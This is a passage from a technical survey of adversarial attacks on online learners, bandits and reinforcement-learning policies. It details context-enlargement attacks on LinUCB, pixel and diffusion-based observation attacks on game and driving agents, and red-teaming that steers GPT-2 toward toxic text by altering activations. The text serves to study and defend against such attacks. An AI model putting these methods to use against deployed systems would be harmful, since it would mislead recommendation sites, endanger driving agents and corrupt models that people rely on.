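The same exponential weights can produce either a strong or a weak learner. Suppose two forecasters give the chance of rain as 0.9 and 0.3, and the learner's weights for them are 0.75 and 0.25. The learner is strong if it announces the weighted average, 0.75, because there is no random draw to anticipate. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, the loss of the average is never more than the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, so the bound proved above covers the learner's actual loss. The learner is weak if it instead announces 0.9 with probability 0.75 and 0.3 otherwise. The same bound then holds on average over its draws, but only if neither the weather nor anyone controlling it is influenced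 by the draw.

Pokutta and Xu suggest, as a rule of thumb, that deterministic algorithms with regret guarantees against adversaries are strong and that algorithms which need randomness for their guarantee are weak. This is consistent with the two-expert game, where a deterministic learner has no such guarantee because it must follow one expert outright. An investor can become a strong learner by dividing money between two funds in proportion to the weights, but a news site cannot divide what it shows a visitor between two articles in the same way.

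Mistaking a weak learner for a strong one has led to a false theorem. Robust optimization searches for a decision x that works well even for the worst possible data u. One form of it is adversarial training, which trains a classifier to withstand altered inputs. A common method uses two programs. In each round, one picks data u and the other responds with a decision x. After many rounds, the average of the decisions should be nearly as good as the best robust decision. A 2015 paper by Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed two versions of this method. In one, the program that picks the data uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to each option's running total and picks the option with the best noisy total.

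Pokutta and Xu give a counterexample in two dimensions. The data program picks u from the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1), and the decision program picks x from the triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0). The question is whether some x achieves $u^\top x \ge 1$ for every u. None does, because changing u from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) reverses the sign of the score. Follow the Perturbed Leader always picks a corner, and the decision program sees which one before it answers:

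| Data u | Best answer x | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | 3 |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The score is at least 1 in every round. If the data program's regret vanished, the average decision would also score nearly 1 against every u, which is the conclusion of the 2015 theorem. But the average lies on the line between (0, 1) and (−2, −1), and every point on that line scores −0.2 or worse against some u. The data program's regret is therefore at least 1.2 per round. The decision (0, 0) would have guaranteed a score of 0, so the method does not find the best decision available.

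The theorem failed because it relied on a weak learner's regret bound holding against an opponent who had already seen the draw. The other version in the 2015 paper, which uses online convex optimization, works on this example.

### When the attacker can read the whole memory

An attacker may know the learner's entire internal state and still not know its next random draw. The most developed model of this comes from research on data streams, where an algorithm answers questions about a long sequence of records while storing only a small summary of them. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a game with three steps per round.

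1. The attacker chooses the next record. It may use all earlier records, all earlier internal states and all the random bits the algorithm has drawn so far.
2. The algorithm updates its summary with the record, draws fresh random bits and gives its answer.
3. The attacker sees the answer, the new summary and the new random bits.

The attacker wins if it makes the algorithm give a wrong answer at any point. In the black-box version of the game, it sees only the answers. Ajtai and colleagues note that data structure researchers often use "adaptive adversary" to mean one who sees the entire structure, which here would be a white-box attacker.

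The attacker eventually sees every random bit, so a draw protects the algorithm only once. Many stream algorithms make their draws at the start and keep using them. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026), a survey, describes a famous one that estimates the sum of the squared counts of all items in the stream. It gives each distinct item a random sign, +1 or −1, adds up the signs of the records as they arrive, and squares the total. An attacker who can read the signs finds one item with each sign and sends 1,000 of both. The total and the estimate are both 0, but the true answer is 2,000,000. If the attacker couldn't read the signs, sending 1,000 each of two items would produce an estimate of 0 half the time and 4,000,000 the other half, which averages out to the right answer.

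Hedge avoids this weakness because it makes a new draw in every round, and the old draws don't help an attacker predict the next one. This protection fails if the draws are computed from a stored seed, as they often are in ordinary software, because an attacker who copies the seed along with the rest of the memory can compute every future draw. Such an attacker is an anticipatory adversary even if it has never watched the learner choose. The stream model excludes this case by supplying new random bits in each round.

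Some tasks require far more memory against a white-box attacker. The algorithm with the random signs needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of possible items. But Ajtai and colleagues proved that against a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power, any algorithm that estimates such a sum to within a certain constant factor needs memory proportional to n. Woodruff and Zhou report in their July 2026 survey that a paper from the same year extended this to every constant factor.

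The proof turns the randomized algorithm into a deterministic one. If the algorithm works even when the attacker can see its state, then whatever the stream so far, some choice of random bits leaves it in a state from which it will probably succeed whatever comes next. One can search for such bits in advance and fix them. But a deterministic method needs about n bits of communication to tell whether two lists of n bits are equal or very different, whereas a randomized method can hash the lists and use only a constant number of bits.

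If the algorithm can keep $k$ random bits secret, the lower bound on memory that Ajtai and colleagues proved falls to the order of $n/2^k$. For a million items, 20 secret bits reduce it to a constant. The proof then no longer rules out a low-memory algorithm, though it doesn't show that one exists.

Randomness can still be useful when the attacker sees everything. Ajtai and colleagues give a randomized algorithm for finding the most frequent items in a stream of m records. Its memory grows with log log m, compared with log m for the standard deterministic method. They also use cryptography to estimate the number of distinct items when the attacker has limited computing time. This algorithm divides the n possible items into blocks, compresses each block with a public random matrix, and counts the blocks whose compressed version is not zero. To fool it, an attacker has to find records that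 do not cancel out but compress to zero, a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of $n^\varepsilon$ for a small constant ε, but the algorithm needs much less memory than n.

### What exposure costs a learner with little memory

Peng and Zhang's strong adaptive adversary closely resembles the white-box attacker in the stream model. They note that Hedge, which they call multiplicative weights, still has regret of order $\sqrt{T \log n}$ against this adversary, where n is now the number of experts. This agrees with the proof above, which does not assume the weights are secret. But Hedge stores a running total for every expert, and a designer with a very large number of experts might want to use less memory.

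A learner can save memory by keeping a small pool of experts, running Hedge on the pool, and replacing the weaker ones from time to time. An attacker who can see the pool may be able to make only its members perform badly. In *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, Peng and Rubinstein (2023) establish how much memory a learner needs for vanishing regret against different adversaries. With n experts and T rounds, memory that grows with a power of log n and log T is enough against an oblivious adversary. The requirement rises to about $\sqrt{n}$ against an adaptive adversary, who sees which experts the learner has followed, and to order n against a strong adaptive adversary, who sees the learner's probabilities. For a million experts, these last two requirements are roughly a thousand and a million units of memory, before constants and logarithmic factors.

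Peng and Zhang had already proved a weaker lower bound on memory for the strong adversary. In their argument, the learner plays a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees its current probabilities and always gives the most damaging reply. A learner with low regret has to reach probabilities that are nearly optimal for the game. Peng and Zhang construct a large family of games whose optimal strategies differ so much that any one set of probabilities is nearly optimal for only a few of them. The learner's probabilities depend on its memory, and S bits can hold only $2^S$ different contents, so a learner with too little memory cannot produce nearly optimal probabilities for most of the games. They conclude that keeping regret below εT takes at least the order of $\min\{(\log_2 n)/\varepsilon,\ n\}$ bits.

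These results apply to learners that see the losses of all experts. In that setting, Hedge keeps its guarantee against a white-box attacker who cannot see the current random draw, but no learner can get a similar guarantee against this attacker with much less memory.

### What regret leaves out when the attacker reacts

In the two-expert game with a visible draw, the learner lost 100 and the better expert lost at most 50, but the learner could not have saved 50 by following that expert throughout. The attacker gives the loss to whichever expert the learner follows, so a learner that followed expert A for all 100 rounds would also have lost 100. If the attacker had instead written down the losses in advance against a deterministic learner, those losses would have stayed the same whatever the learner did, and following the better expert would have saved 50.

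Ordinary regret does not distinguish between these cases. It takes the losses as they turned out and asks what a fixed choice would have lost on them. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret as an alternative. They write the loss in round t as $f_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$, so that it can depend on everything the learner has done so far. Policy regret is then

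$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right] - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a, \dots, a).$$

In the second sum, the adversary reacts to a learner that chose a from the beginning. The corresponding term in ordinary regret is $f_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a)$, which keeps the learner's real history and replaces only the action in round t with a. If the adversary is oblivious, the two measures are the same.

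No learner can guarantee vanishing policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The proof by Arora and colleagues needs only an action y that the learner chooses in the first round with some probability p > 0. If the learner chooses y, the adversary sets every loss from the second round on to 1. Otherwise all losses are 0. The ordinary regret is zero because all actions do equally well in each round. But the learner's expected loss is about pT, while always choosing any other action would have lost nothing. For a learner that starts by picking one of ten arms at random, the expected loss is about 100,000 over a million rounds.

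The learner's first choice in this example is a mistake it can never repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes a related criticism, that standard online learning evaluates a learner against the best policy on the same inputs even when the learner's earlier actions affected those inputs.

Arora and colleagues also describe a white-box attack designed for Exp3 in which the attacker doesn't see the current draw. The attacker repeats Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to its current probability. An arm that becomes more likely also gets a higher loss, so the probabilities settle at 1/K each, and every arm then has a loss of 1/K per round. Exp3's ordinary regret is small because no arm is better than any other, but its total loss is around T/K.

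A player who had stuck to one arm would have lost far less against the same attacker. Exp3's update divides each observed loss by the arm's probability. The attacker sets the loss equal to that probability, so each round adds exactly 1 to the arm's estimated total loss. The arm's probability in the attacker's simulation therefore drops quickly, and so does the loss the attacker assigns to it. Exp3's policy regret is linear in T, even though its ordinary regret bound still holds.

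Policy regret can vanish if the adversary has a bounded memory, which means that its reaction depends only on the learner's last m actions. Arora and colleagues turn any bandit algorithm with an ordinary regret bound R into one for this case by grouping the rounds into batches of τ. The learner plays one action throughout a batch and then updates once, using the average loss. If τ is larger than m, the policy regret is at most

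$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the algorithm's ordinary regret over T/τ batches, with each batch counting for τ rounds. The second covers the first m rounds of each batch, when the adversary may still be reacting to the previous action. The third covers an incomplete batch at the end. For an algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the best batch length is of order $T^{1/3}$, and policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the batches are about 100 rounds long and policy regret is on the order of 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret bound of around 1,000.

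The slower rate is hard to avoid. A learner that incurs extra loss whenever it changes its action faces an adversary with a memory of one round. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) found in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that the attainable rate for bandits in this case is $T^{2/3}$.

Batches also make a learner predictable. An attacker who sees the first choice in a batch of 100 knows the other 99 and can give each of them a loss of 1, which makes the ordinary regret linear again. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) give another case of low policy regret with high ordinary regret. Their adversary looks at the learner's last two actions. If the two are the same, the learner earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differ, it earns nothing whatever it does. Repeating one action forever earns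 T/2, the most possible over a long run, so the policy regret is close to zero. The ordinary regret is about T/2, because switching would have earned 1 instead of 1/2 in every round. But a learner can keep both measures low in this game by playing a, a, b, b, a, a and so on. It earns 1 in every second round, which also adds up to about T/2, and its ordinary regret is low because no other choice would have earned more in any round. The example therefore does not support the paper's claim that no learner can keep both measures low.

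The same paper shows that low ordinary regret does imply low policy regret in a two-player game if both players use no-regret algorithms that change their probabilities slowly, as Hedge and Exp3 do. The result covers opponents who are learning to improve their own payoffs, but an attacker who wants the learner to fail has no reason to play that way.

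## Attacks on what the learner sees before it acts

Because LinUCB's next choice is predictable, an attacker can mislead the algorithm without changing any rewards. Garcelon and colleagues do this by altering the contexts it stores.

### Enlarging the context

The attacker sits between a news site and its visitors and can change only the numbers that describe each visitor. It wants LinUCB to choose from a set of target arms in almost every round.

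1. The attacker reads the true context x and computes which arm LinUCB would choose for it.
2. If that arm is a target, the attacker passes x on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it multiplies every number in x by a factor c greater than 1 and passes on cx.
4. LinUCB chooses an arm, receives the real visitor's reward, and stores that reward with the context it was shown.

After step 3, LinUCB still picks the arm the attacker dislikes in that round, because multiplying x by c multiplies both parts of every arm's score by c and leaves the ranking unchanged. But LinUCB then records an ordinary reward with an oversized context, so its regression estimates that this arm yields little reward relative to the size of its context.

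Suppose the context is a single number that always equals 1, a rival arm has a true coefficient of 0.8, and the target earns 0.2. Whenever the site shows the rival, the attacker multiplies the context by c = 10. The site records a context of 10 and a reward of about 0.8, so it estimates the rival's coefficient at about 0.08. For the next unaltered context of 1, it predicts a reward of about 0.08 for the rival and ranks the target higher.

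The attack also shrinks the uncertainty bonus. In the version of LinUCB used in the earlier table, $A$ starts at 1, $b$ starts at 0, α is 1 and ties go to the first arm, here the rival. Changing the context from 1 to 10 in one round adds 100 to the rival's $A$ and 8 to its $b$, so its score for a context of 1 drops to 8/101 + 1/√101, or about 0.18. Without noise, the target's score always stays above 0.2, because its bonus is larger than the amount by which its estimate falls short of 0.2. The site therefore never shows the rival again, and the attacker has changed the contexts by a total of only 9. Noisy rewards and longer contexts require more attacked rounds.

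In general, if the attacker has enlarged the context every time LinUCB chose arm a, the learner's estimate is

$$\tilde\theta_a = \frac{1}{c}\,\hat\theta_a\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{c^2}\right),$$

where λ is the penalty on large weights and $\hat\theta_a(\lambda/c^2)$ is what the same regression would find from the true contexts with the smaller penalty $\lambda/c^2$.

The attacker needs to know the algorithm because the attack must enlarge only some contexts. If the attacker enlarged every context, the target's coefficient would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02 while the rival's shrank to 0.08, and the rival would still score higher. To know which rounds to alter, the attacker must run a copy of LinUCB and feed it the same false contexts. The attack also relies on LinUCB's regression and on a scoring rule that ignores the scale of the context. Garcelon and colleagues' attack on rewards needs none of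 this. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) attacks contexts with a substitute model trained on the learner's observed choices.

### What the theorem guarantees

To choose c, the attacker needs a positive number ν such that, for every context, at least one target arm has an expected reward of at least ν. No arm's expected reward exceeds 1, so setting c = 2/ν makes every rival arm's expected reward appear to be at most ν/2.

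Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Kδ, LinUCB then chooses a non-target arm at most

$$32K^2\left(\frac{\lambda}{c^2} + \sigma^2 d\,\log\frac{\lambda d + TL^2c^2}{d\lambda\delta}\right)^3$$

times in T rounds. Here K is the number of arms, d the number of entries in a context, σ the noise level and L the largest length a context may have. The bound on the total cost is 2/ν times as large.

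The proof looks at a round in which LinUCB would still choose a rival a for the true context x. The rival's shrunken score must then be at least as high as the target's, which is very probably at least ν. Let $u_a(x)$ be the bonus that the rival would have had if the learner had stored the true contexts. Multiplying both scores by c = 2/ν gives

$$2 \le x^\top\theta_a + 2u_a(x) \le 1 + 2u_a(x),$$

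so the bonus must be at least one half. Each time LinUCB chooses the rival, it learns more about it and the bonus falls, so this cannot happen often.

The paper's abstract gives the attack cost as O(log T), but the bound in the theorem is the cube of a logarithm. For a million rounds, the natural logarithm is about 14 and its cube about 2,600. Rearranging the last inequality in the proof gives the square, about 190, so the theorem's bound may be looser than necessary. Constants make the bound much larger. With ten arms, 30 entries per context and a noise variance of 0.01, as in the paper's synthetic experiment, and with ν = 0.2, it allows roughly 910,000 non-target choices in a million rounds, so evidence that the attack works over runs of that length has to come from experiments.

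The theorem also assumes that honest contexts are no longer than νL/2. With ν = 0.2, that is a tenth of the permitted length L, which leaves just enough room to enlarge them tenfold. If honest contexts are longer, the attacker has to cap the enlarged ones at L or break a limit that the site can easily check, and Garcelon and colleagues give no cost bound for the capped version. A site that rescaled every context to the same length before using it would cancel the enlargement. The attacker would then have to change the context's direction, meaning the proportions between its entries.

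### Does randomization protect the learner?

The theorem covers only learners whose choice the attacker can predict. Garcelon and colleagues also tried the attack on ε-greedy and linear Thompson sampling. Linear Thompson sampling draws a random coefficient vector for each arm, centred on that arm's current estimate, and picks the arm with the highest resulting score.

The experiments used a synthetic problem with ten arms and two sets of real ratings. The Jester data contained ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people, and the MovieLens ratings were used to build a problem with 3,794 films. The targets were a random 30 percent of the arms, and the attacker knew their exact minimum reward, which a real attacker would have to estimate. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the learner chose a target, without and with the attack, averaged over 20 runs of a million rounds each.

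| Learner | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.91 → 98.55 | 26.59 → 98.36 | 31.13 → 99.61 |
| ε-greedy | 25.7 → 89.71 | 25.85 → 99.85 | 31.78 → 99.92 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2 → 30.93 | 26.10 → 97.26 | 33.24 → 98.82 |

The attack worked well on LinUCB even though the contexts in these experiments were longer than the theorem allows. Garcelon and colleagues were surprised that it also worked on ε-greedy, but this learner rarely chose at random. They describe an exploration rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, which gives about 2,000 random choices in a million rounds, or 0.2 percent.

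The attacker gained almost nothing in only one case, Thompson sampling on the synthetic data. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that the random draws interfered with the attack. If the attacker enlarges the context because it expects the learner to choose a rival, but the learner draws the target, the attack lowers the target's estimate instead of the rival's. In the one-number example, if this happens in the target's first round, the target's estimate is 0.02. The site would then have to show the target with an unaltered context another 51 times before its estimate rose above the rival's 0.08, because the regression gives an enlarged context 100 times the weight of an unaltered one.

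This does not explain why the attack steered the same learner on Jester and MovieLens, and Garcelon and colleagues do not settle that question. Under attack, the learner's regret grew in proportion to T on all three data sets, including the synthetic one, where it rarely chose the target. False contexts had corrupted what it learned, so the attack still harmed it on the synthetic data even though randomization kept the attacker from steering it.

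The attack also wasn't adaptive in the sense that Carlini and colleagues recommend, because it was designed for a deterministic learner. An attacker who knows Thompson sampling's probabilities could, for example, enlarge the context only when the learner is unlikely to choose a target. These experiments therefore don't show how well Thompson sampling would resist an attack designed for it.

### Attacking a single visitor

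Intercepting every visitor's data is difficult because sites usually encrypt and authenticate their connections. Garcelon and colleagues therefore also study the malware case mentioned earlier, in which the attacker can change only one person's context. The attacker knows LinUCB's current state and looks for the smallest change y to the true context x† that makes a target arm win at once:

$$\min_y \lVert y\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{a\notin A^\dagger} s_a(x^\dagger+y) + \xi \le \max_{a\in A^\dagger} s_a(x^\dagger+y).$$

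Here $s_a$ is arm a's LinUCB score, $A^\dagger$ is the set of targets and ξ is a small safety margin. This attack is much closer to an adversarial example than the enlargement attack is, because it changes the learner's current choice.

Sometimes no such y exists. Suppose three rivals have the coefficient vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and ignore uncertainty for the moment. A target with coefficients (0.3, 0.3) lies inside the triangle they form. For any context, its score is a weighted average of the rivals' scores, with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. That average cannot exceed the highest rival score, so no false context can make the target win.

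A target with coefficients (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the triangle. If the visitor's context is (1, 0), the first rival scores 1 and the target 0.6. Moving the context to just past (0.69, 0.46), a distance of about 0.55, puts the target ahead.

For each arm, LinUCB keeps a confidence set, an ellipsoid of coefficient vectors compatible with its data, and scores the arm by the most favourable vector in the set. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the attack is possible exactly when some vector in a target arm's ellipsoid lies outside the convex hull of all the rival arms' ellipsoids, the smallest convex region that contains them. An arm that LinUCB has rarely tried has a large ellipsoid, which is more likely to extend beyond this region.

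If a target is the best arm for some visitors, the condition holds in all but about √T rounds of an unattacked run. An attack removes this guarantee because the learner stores this visitor's true rewards with false contexts, so its ellipsoids may no longer contain the true coefficients.

The search for y is not a convex problem, so Garcelon and colleagues also tested a faster version that replaces the target's ellipsoid with the single vector at its centre. Against Thompson sampling, they required the target to win with a probability of 95 percent. Computing that probability exactly for many arms is an open problem, and they replaced it with a separate condition for each rival. In 40 runs, with the worst arm for the chosen visitor as the target, they found these success rates, in percent:

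| Learner and method | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, full search | 88.30 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| LinUCB, faster version | 13.76 | 97.81 | 4.09 |
| ε-greedy, full search | 99.98 | 99.95 | 99.97 |
| Linear Thompson sampling, faster version | 18.21 | 80.48 | 5.56 |

Without an attack, no learner chose the target for that visitor in more than 0.39 percent of rounds. Garcelon and colleagues attribute the good results on Jester to its geometry. Only 5 percent of its arms lie within the convex hull of the others, compared with 8 percent for MovieLens and 20 percent for the synthetic data. Geometry cannot be the whole explanation, because the faster version did worse on MovieLens than on the synthetic problem.

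There is no full-search result for Thompson sampling, so the low attack success rates against it may be due to the weaker method rather than its random draws. Attacks on LinUCB that used the same kind of shortcut had success rates about as low on two of the three data sets.

The attacker has to change the context at every visit, so the total amount of change grows in proportion to the number of visits. This attack fails the criterion that the total must grow more slowly than T. Someone who controls one device may still care more about whether each change is small enough to go unnoticed.

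### False observations for a trained policy

Altering one visitor's context to cause one wrong choice resembles older attacks on reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect the situation it faces next, as in a video game. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. Researchers usually attack the policy after training, when its weights are fixed and they can use gradients as they would against an image classifier.

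In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the frames seen by neural networks that played four Atari games. Game frames have no correct labels, unlike the images used to train classifiers, so they assumed that the policy plays well and treated its preferred action as correct. They then used the fast gradient sign method to make that action less likely. One training method, DQN, produces a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value. That choice has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of the value estimates, much as an attacker can use a classifier's scores before they are rounded.

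In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. The steps in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so the attacker would have to insert such a change after any conversion to 8 bits, or rounding would erase it. Changing a few pixels by large amounts did even more damage for the same total change. In one frame of Pong, the best such change added a fake ball below the real one.

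Huang and colleagues also computed the changes from a policy that they had trained separately. This attack did less harm when the attacker knew the training method but not the victim's weights, and less still when the attacker knew neither. When the attack changed a few pixels, however, an attacker who didn't know the training method did nearly as much damage in most cases as one who had the victim's weights.

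This attack makes the policy choose badly in each frame but does not consider which mistakes will be costly later. A model named the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, defines the worst possible sequence of false observations. In state s, the attacker may show the agent any observation from a permitted set B(s). For a fixed policy π, the lowest total reward V(s) that the attacker can force from state s onwards satisfies

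$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

where p gives the probability of each next state, R the reward, and γ < 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The false observation $\tilde s$ appears only in the policy. The world itself still responds to the true state, just as a visitor's clicks still depend on the true context.

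The equation describes an ordinary planning problem in which the attacker's moves are observations, so the attacker can train its own reinforcement learning agent to solve it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes how defences changed in response. Researchers first trained policies to respond similarly to similar observations, which limits the loss in theory, but these policies did not withstand stronger attacks. Later methods alternated between training the policy and training an attacker against it. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), even leading robust agents failed when researchers changed observations in directions that many policies are sensitive to.

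More recent attacks drop the limit on pixel changes. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows the policy, all of its defences and the true state at every step. The attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce realistic frames that fit the frames before them, and steers it towards images that make the policy choose a low-value action. In a driving simulator, for example, it removes the pedestrians from a crosswalk. Small pixel noise leaves the pedestrians in the image, and a defence that cleans up images can remove the noise.

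Sun and colleagues report that their attack defeats all known defences and lowers total reward by more than 50 percent in various environments. This result is consistent with defences that guarantee safety only against small pixel changes, because erasing a pedestrian is a larger change. But it shows that such guarantees cover little if the attacker can replace the whole image.

### When the agent expects to be deceived

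A policy designed for unaltered observations is easy to exploit, so researchers also ask which policy is best for an agent that knows an attacker is falsifying its input. Suppose the state is always "left" or always "right", and the agent earns 1 in each round that its action matches the state but does not see this reward. The attacker can report either state. An agent that trusts the report earns nothing, because the attacker always reports the opposite state. An agent that picks its action by a fresh coin toss each round earns one half per round on average, even if the attacker knows its policy. As with Hedge, this works only if the attacker cannot predict the toss.

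In the same example, no policy is best for every starting state. "Always go left" is perfect if the starting state is left, and "always go right" is perfect if it is right. But the attacker can report "left" forever in both cases, so the agent can't tell which state it started in.

Zhang and colleagues had shown this problem for policies without memory. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can remain when the agent remembers all its past observations. Memory can still raise the agent's reward, because it may let the agent notice that a sequence of observations makes no sense. Sun and colleagues make their false frames fit the preceding ones for this reason.

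If the probabilities of the starting states are given, a best policy exists. Kaplowitz and colleagues show that the policy with the highest guaranteed reward is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. An attacker who learns this policy therefore cannot push the agent's expected reward below the guarantee. The researchers approximate such pairs by splitting each round into two stages, one in which only the attacker's move counts and one in which only the agent's does. So far they have tested the method on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

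### Opponents that read the victim's mind

An opponent can also exploit a trained policy without falsifying anything. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), two agents play simulated football, each controlling a team of eleven. One agent, the victim, has a fixed policy. The other sees the same pitch and can also read some of the victim's internal state before moving.

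Casper and colleagues gave different opponents different parts of that state. Some saw the victim's probabilities for its 19 possible actions and its estimate of how well the game was going. Others saw the activations in the last layer of its network, and some saw all of this. A control group saw only the pitch. The probabilities partly reveal the victim's next move. The victim's estimate is useful because, in a contest, the opponent's prospects are roughly the negative of the victim's, and the opponent would otherwise have to learn to estimate them from scratch.

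All of the mind-reading opponents did better than the control group against 20 victims. Those that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the control group after 50 million. In the earlier terminology, an opponent that sees the victim's action probabilities but not the action it samples is a strong adaptive adversary. The difference between seeing the probabilities and seeing the sampled action was small here, because the victims' training had penalized random play.

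The advantage was much smaller in a second experiment, where attackers learned to make the language model GPT-2 produce toxic text by altering activations inside the network. Attackers that could read the activations learned faster, but the "black-box" attackers had caught up after 150,000 steps. The black-box attackers could also alter the activations, but without reading them first, so the experiment measures the value of reading activations rather than the value of access in general.

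Casper and colleagues also hoped that training against opponents that can read an agent's internal state would make agents more robust. The first version of *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman) reported that it did. They trained simulated walking robots against such opponents and then changed the robots' mass and friction. The average reward was 1,019 in one environment, compared with 914 for training against ordinary opponents, and 716 in the other, compared with 645. Only one of their four statistical tests gave a p-value below 0.05. The later version reports only the first environment and finds no clear improvement.

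The positive results are better evidence that the method is useful for testing than that criminals could use it, because a company can read its own system's activations and an outsider usually cannot. Casper and colleagues expect the method to help developers more than attackers. They also argue that auditors who can only query a system may miss weaknesses that internal access would reveal.

### Learning from altered inputs

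The policies in these experiments had stopped learning, but an online learner can correct itself if it finds out what really happened. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies how much this helps when an adversary alters every input. The learner labels each input as 0 or 1, and each round runs as follows.

1. The adversary shows the learner an altered input z.
2. The learner predicts a label.
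3. The adversary reveals a clean input x and its label. It may choose any x that it was allowed to turn into z.
4. The learner counts a mistake if its prediction was wrong.

The adversary knows how the learner would label every input. It also chooses the clean inputs and their labels, which in earlier theory usually came from a fixed probability distribution.

Ashkezari first assumes that some rule in a known class H correctly labels every clean input and every permitted alteration of it. In each round, the adversary shows the learner an input z that could have come from either of two clean inputs, one labeled 0 and the other labeled 1. After the learner predicts a label, the adversary reveals whichever clean input makes the prediction wrong. It can continue as long as some rule in H still fits everything revealed so far, whatever the learner predicts. The number of mistakes the adversary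 can force depends on the largest number of rounds it can guarantee, a dimension that Ashkezari writes $L_U(H)$.

The best learner makes exactly $L_U(H)$ mistakes in the worst case. It keeps a list of the rules that still fit. When there are two possible clean inputs, it finds the rules that would still fit under each label and predicts the label whose remaining rules have the higher dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the list by at least one. If z could have come from many clean inputs, the learner compares each candidate labelled 0 with each candidate labelled 1 and predicts the label of a candidate that wins all its comparisons.

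For example, a spam filter might have to label eight words, with H containing all 256 ways to label them. If the spammer cannot alter the words, it can force a mistake on every one. If it can replace each word with one variant, such as "free" with "fr33", and the eight words form four pairs, then a rule that is right whichever form the spammer sends must give both forms the same label. Once the filter learns the label of one form, it knows the label of the other, so it makes at most four mistakes.

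A more powerful adversary causes fewer mistakes because of the assumption that some rule withstands every alteration. This assumption becomes stricter as the adversary gains options. Any such rule also labels the altered inputs correctly, so a learner could ignore the clean inputs, treat the altered ones as ordinary data, and make no more mistakes than the usual theory of online learning allows. Using the clean inputs as well can only reduce that number.

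Real data usually don't permit a perfect rule. When no rule is perfect, Ashkezari bounds the expected regret of a randomized learner by the order of $\sqrt{T L_U(H)\log T}$ and shows that no learner can do better than the order of $\sqrt{T L_U(H)}$. If the dimension $L_U(H)$ is 4 and there are a million rounds, these expressions are about 7,400 and 2,000, before constants. The comparison favours the learner because it is counted wrong only if it mislabels the input it received, while the fixed rules it competes with are counted wrong if any permitted alteration would have made them mislabel the input. The upper bound does not cover an anticipatory adversary, because Ashkezari proves it for each fixed sequence of inputs and labels.

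A defender may not know which alterations are possible. If it has a finite list of candidate sets of alterations, and some rule in H withstands the true set, it can run one copy of the learner for each candidate and predict with the majority. It drops every copy that makes a mistake and brings them all back when none is left. Each mistake by the majority removes at least half of the remaining copies, and the copy with the true set makes at most $L_U(H)$ mistakes. The defender therefore makes at most $(L_U(H)+1)\log_2 G$ mistakes with G candidate sets, or 20 when the dimension $L_U(H)$ is 4 and there are 16 sets.

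A news site whose contexts have been falsified is in a worse position, because nobody tells it the true context afterwards. If it learned the true context and stored that instead, Garcelon and colleagues' enlargement attack would have no effect, because it never changes the current choice and works only through the stored record. The attack on a single visitor would still cause the wrong choice in that round. Ashkezari's open questions include how to learn without the clean input and how to learn when feedback covers only the chosen option. A site that runs LinUCB faces both difficulties, though researchers have designed bandit algorithms that tolerate limited changes to the context.

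## Attacks on rewards and actions after the learner has chosen

An attacker who falsifies contexts must predict the learner's choice, and the prediction can be wrong if the learner randomizes. An attacker who alters the reward, or swaps the action before the web server carries it out, has already seen the choice and doesn't need to predict the current random draw.

Jun and colleagues study the reward attacker against ε-greedy and UCB. In each round, the attacker subtracts a number α from the honest reward. It knows the learner's internal state because both algorithms store only how often they have chosen each arm and the average reward they received from it, and the attacker delivered all of those rewards. It does not know the arms' true average rewards.

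### The oracle attack

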